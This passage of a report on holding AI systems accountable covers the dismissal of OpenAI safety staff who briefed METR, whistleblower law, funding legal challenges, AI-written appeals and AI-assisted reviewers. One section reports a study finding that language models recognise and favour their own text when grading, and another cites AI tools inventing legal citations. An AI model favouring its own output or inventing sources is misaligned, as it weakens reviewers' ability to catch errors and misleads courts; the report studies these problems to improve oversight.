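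About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, and he and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It attributes the dismissals to a "breach of trust" and says they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

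The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruitment work and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its corporate interests. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

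Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. The accounts could also both be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. In a joint letter, the three say that current staff are now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. The dismissals came too late to affect METR's August report, so any effect would show up in later investigations.

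Existing law only partly protects staff who brief outside evaluators. Since January 2026, SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, has prohibited developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator may therefore have less protection than one who goes to a government office.

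A company could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its staff may show the evaluator. Someone outside the management chain would settle any disagreement, and could also review the dismissal of any employee who had worked with the evaluator in the past year. These rules would also help the company, because it could point to a specific breach instead of asking the public to trust it.

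A company can also weaken internal challenge without dismissing anyone. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but outsiders find it harder to tell who is responsible for it and whether it still has as many staff.

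### What courts, journalists and campaigners need

Courts have the strongest powers to obtain evidence, but judges seldom have the technical knowledge to interpret it. Although the Vienna court in the Dun & Bradstreet case could appoint an expert, many tribunals have no budget for one. An ombudsman can usually investigate more cheaply than a court, but often can only recommend a remedy.

*ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, published by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, quotes the member of parliament Victoria Collins, who says that the burden of challenging harmful systems "must not fall on individual members of the public". She would give the responsibility to government and industry. That is reasonable for prevention, but a department and its supplier are poor judges of their own mistakes, so independent challengers still need money to bring cases.

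Governments could fund legal challenges to AI systems with a small share of what they spend on AI. Open Rights Group estimates that the UK public sector has about 1,500 AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion in total. Setting aside 1 per cent of that would create a fund of £33.5 million. A case like the one against Idaho's care algorithm would cost roughly £230,000, assuming 2,000 hours of legal work at £100 an hour plus experts' fees, so the fund could pay for about 145 such cases. An independent body would have to run the fund, because a department that chose which challenges to finance could avoid those that threatened it.

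Open Rights Group doubts that lawsuits are enough, because a judgment against one system cannot address systemic problems with the technology. Even the South African judgment concerned only one grant, though it declared whole regulations invalid. Courts also can't write a government's purchasing policy.

Journalists and researchers need protection from the companies they study. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertisements from volunteers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit the next year and wrote that it was about "punishing" the group for its speech. Even when a lawsuit fails, a small organisation has to spend time and money defending itself, and others may drop projects for fear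 of being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith.

### Appeals written with AI

AI can make some challengers stronger. A chatbot can turn a claimant's confused account into a clear letter, find the rule that applies and translate the reply. This costs the claimant almost nothing, and it could help most where difficult forms now lead people to give up. But it also makes weak complaints easier to write, and readers may miss an invented fact in a polished letter.

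In a 2025 case against Qatar National Bank, the High Court in London found that 18 of the 45 authorities cited for the claimant did not exist. The claimant had researched them with AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked them. A false citation takes a few seconds to generate, but a judge or an opponent may spend half an hour establishing that the case does not exist.

A surge in appeals could cancel out the gain. In the earlier example, a benefits agency refused 200,000 people, 50,000 of them wrongly. Before chatbots, 10 per cent of the wrongly refused who learn of the refusal appeal. Suppose that 1 per cent of the rightly refused also appeal, and that the agency can hear 7,000 appeals a year. Suppose chatbots then raise the appeal rate to 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

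| | Before chatbots | With chatbots | With chatbots and twice the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 1,200 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Appeals heard in the year | 5,200 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Errors corrected in the year | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Appeals still waiting | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |

With chatbots but no extra capacity, the agency hears half of the appeals, including about 4,000 from people it wrongly refused. It corrects as many errors as before, while 7,000 people wait. If it doubles its capacity, it corrects twice as many. These figures are invented, but in general, making complaints easier improves a system only if its reviewers can keep up.

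An agency that receives AI-written appeals would do better to ask every appellant for the disputed fact and a document that supports it than to ban such appeals or charge a fee. A long letter would then be unnecessary. The agency could also group appeals that raise the same point and decide that point once. A ban would be hard to enforce and would mostly hurt honest people who need help with writing, while a fee would deter poor claimants along with weak claims.

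### How AI can help reviewers

Reviewers can also use AI. A language model could sort the 13,000 tribunal decisions a year that the Robodebt appeals branch had no time to read. If it found 100 rulings that questioned income averaging, a lawyer could check them in a few days, and 100 confirmed rulings would be ample evidence of a pattern.

Confirming that the model missed nothing is much harder. If the lawyer reads 300 of the other 12,900 rulings and finds no further examples, the true rate among them could still be as high as 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300), or about 129 rulings. The model might have missed more examples than it found. Such omissions hardly matter to someone looking for a pattern, but a single overlooked document may decide an individual appeal. Reviewers can therefore rely on AI more safely to find common faults than to dismiss a particular complaint.

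### Reviewers who depend on the system under review

A reviewer who uses the same model as the original decision maker may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a tool gets 50 of every 1,000 drafts wrong. An independent reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves ten. A reviewer who relies on a model that makes half of the same errors will miss those 25. Catching 80 per cent of the other 25 leaves another five, so 30 wrong decisions go out instead of ten.

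Models can also be biased towards their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that some language models could recognise text they had written and tended to score it above text that human judges considered equally good. The models they tested are now old, but an agency can check its current model by having it grade unlabelled drafts, some its own and some written by people, and comparing its grades with those of experienced staff.

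Reviewers can also depend on a system in less obvious ways. A judge who reads the Nevada tool's summary of the hearing instead of the evidence can't see what the summary left out. Similarly, a regulator that can view a company's logs only through the company's own software can't see what that software leaves out. And a referee who needs the tool to meet a weekly target will be reluctant to report a fault that might lead the agency to switch it off. The remedy for the first two problems is to give reviewers the original file and tools from another source. The third calls for a target that allows for days without the tool.

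Because another supplier's model may share many of the same errors, at least some reviews should begin with a person reading the file without AI help. The agency can then compare those reviews with the AI-assisted ones to estimate how many errors the assisted reviewers miss.

### Whether institutions can adapt

Some critics doubt that better-resourced reviewers would be enough. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the design of AI systems is incompatible with the institutions that democracy needs, such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises their claim that AI harms these institutions even when it works as intended. On their account, people stop developing expertise because a machine supplies the answer, and decisions pass through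 fewer points where someone could object. People also deal with software instead of each other, which weakens the human connections that gave institutions their legitimacy.

On this view, a regulator that adopts AI to read complaints faster makes the problem worse, because its staff gradually lose the judgement that made it useful. The fall in unaided detection among Polish doctors is consistent with the first part of the argument. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no clear loss, which is some evidence that the decline is not inevitable. Robodebt also complicates the argument. Officials there ignored legal advice and hundreds of rulings while using a calculation that required only division, so an institution can fail in this way without AI.

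Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI will transform society and that leaving institutions as they are is inadequate. But they expect the pace to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do, which leaves room for deliberate reform. They also think AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Deciding whether a claimant has had a fair hearing is open-ended, so if they are right, human reviewers should remain valuable for some time.

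The disagreement is partly about whether the damage comes from AI itself or from how organisations adopt it. Suppose an office makes sure staff keep practising without AI, funds independent challengers and keeps its appeals open. It will still lose expertise, only more slowly, if Hartzog and Silbey are right, but should be able to keep it while using the tools if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are. An agency could begin to test this by introducing a tool with these protections in some offices and without them in others, then comparing how well staff decide cases unaided after three years.

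Reform takes time even if the optimists are right about what is possible. In the Bank of England's survey, 40 per cent of firms rate critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63 per cent expect it to be one in one to three years. A regulator that starts recruiting specialists today may need most of that period to find and train them.
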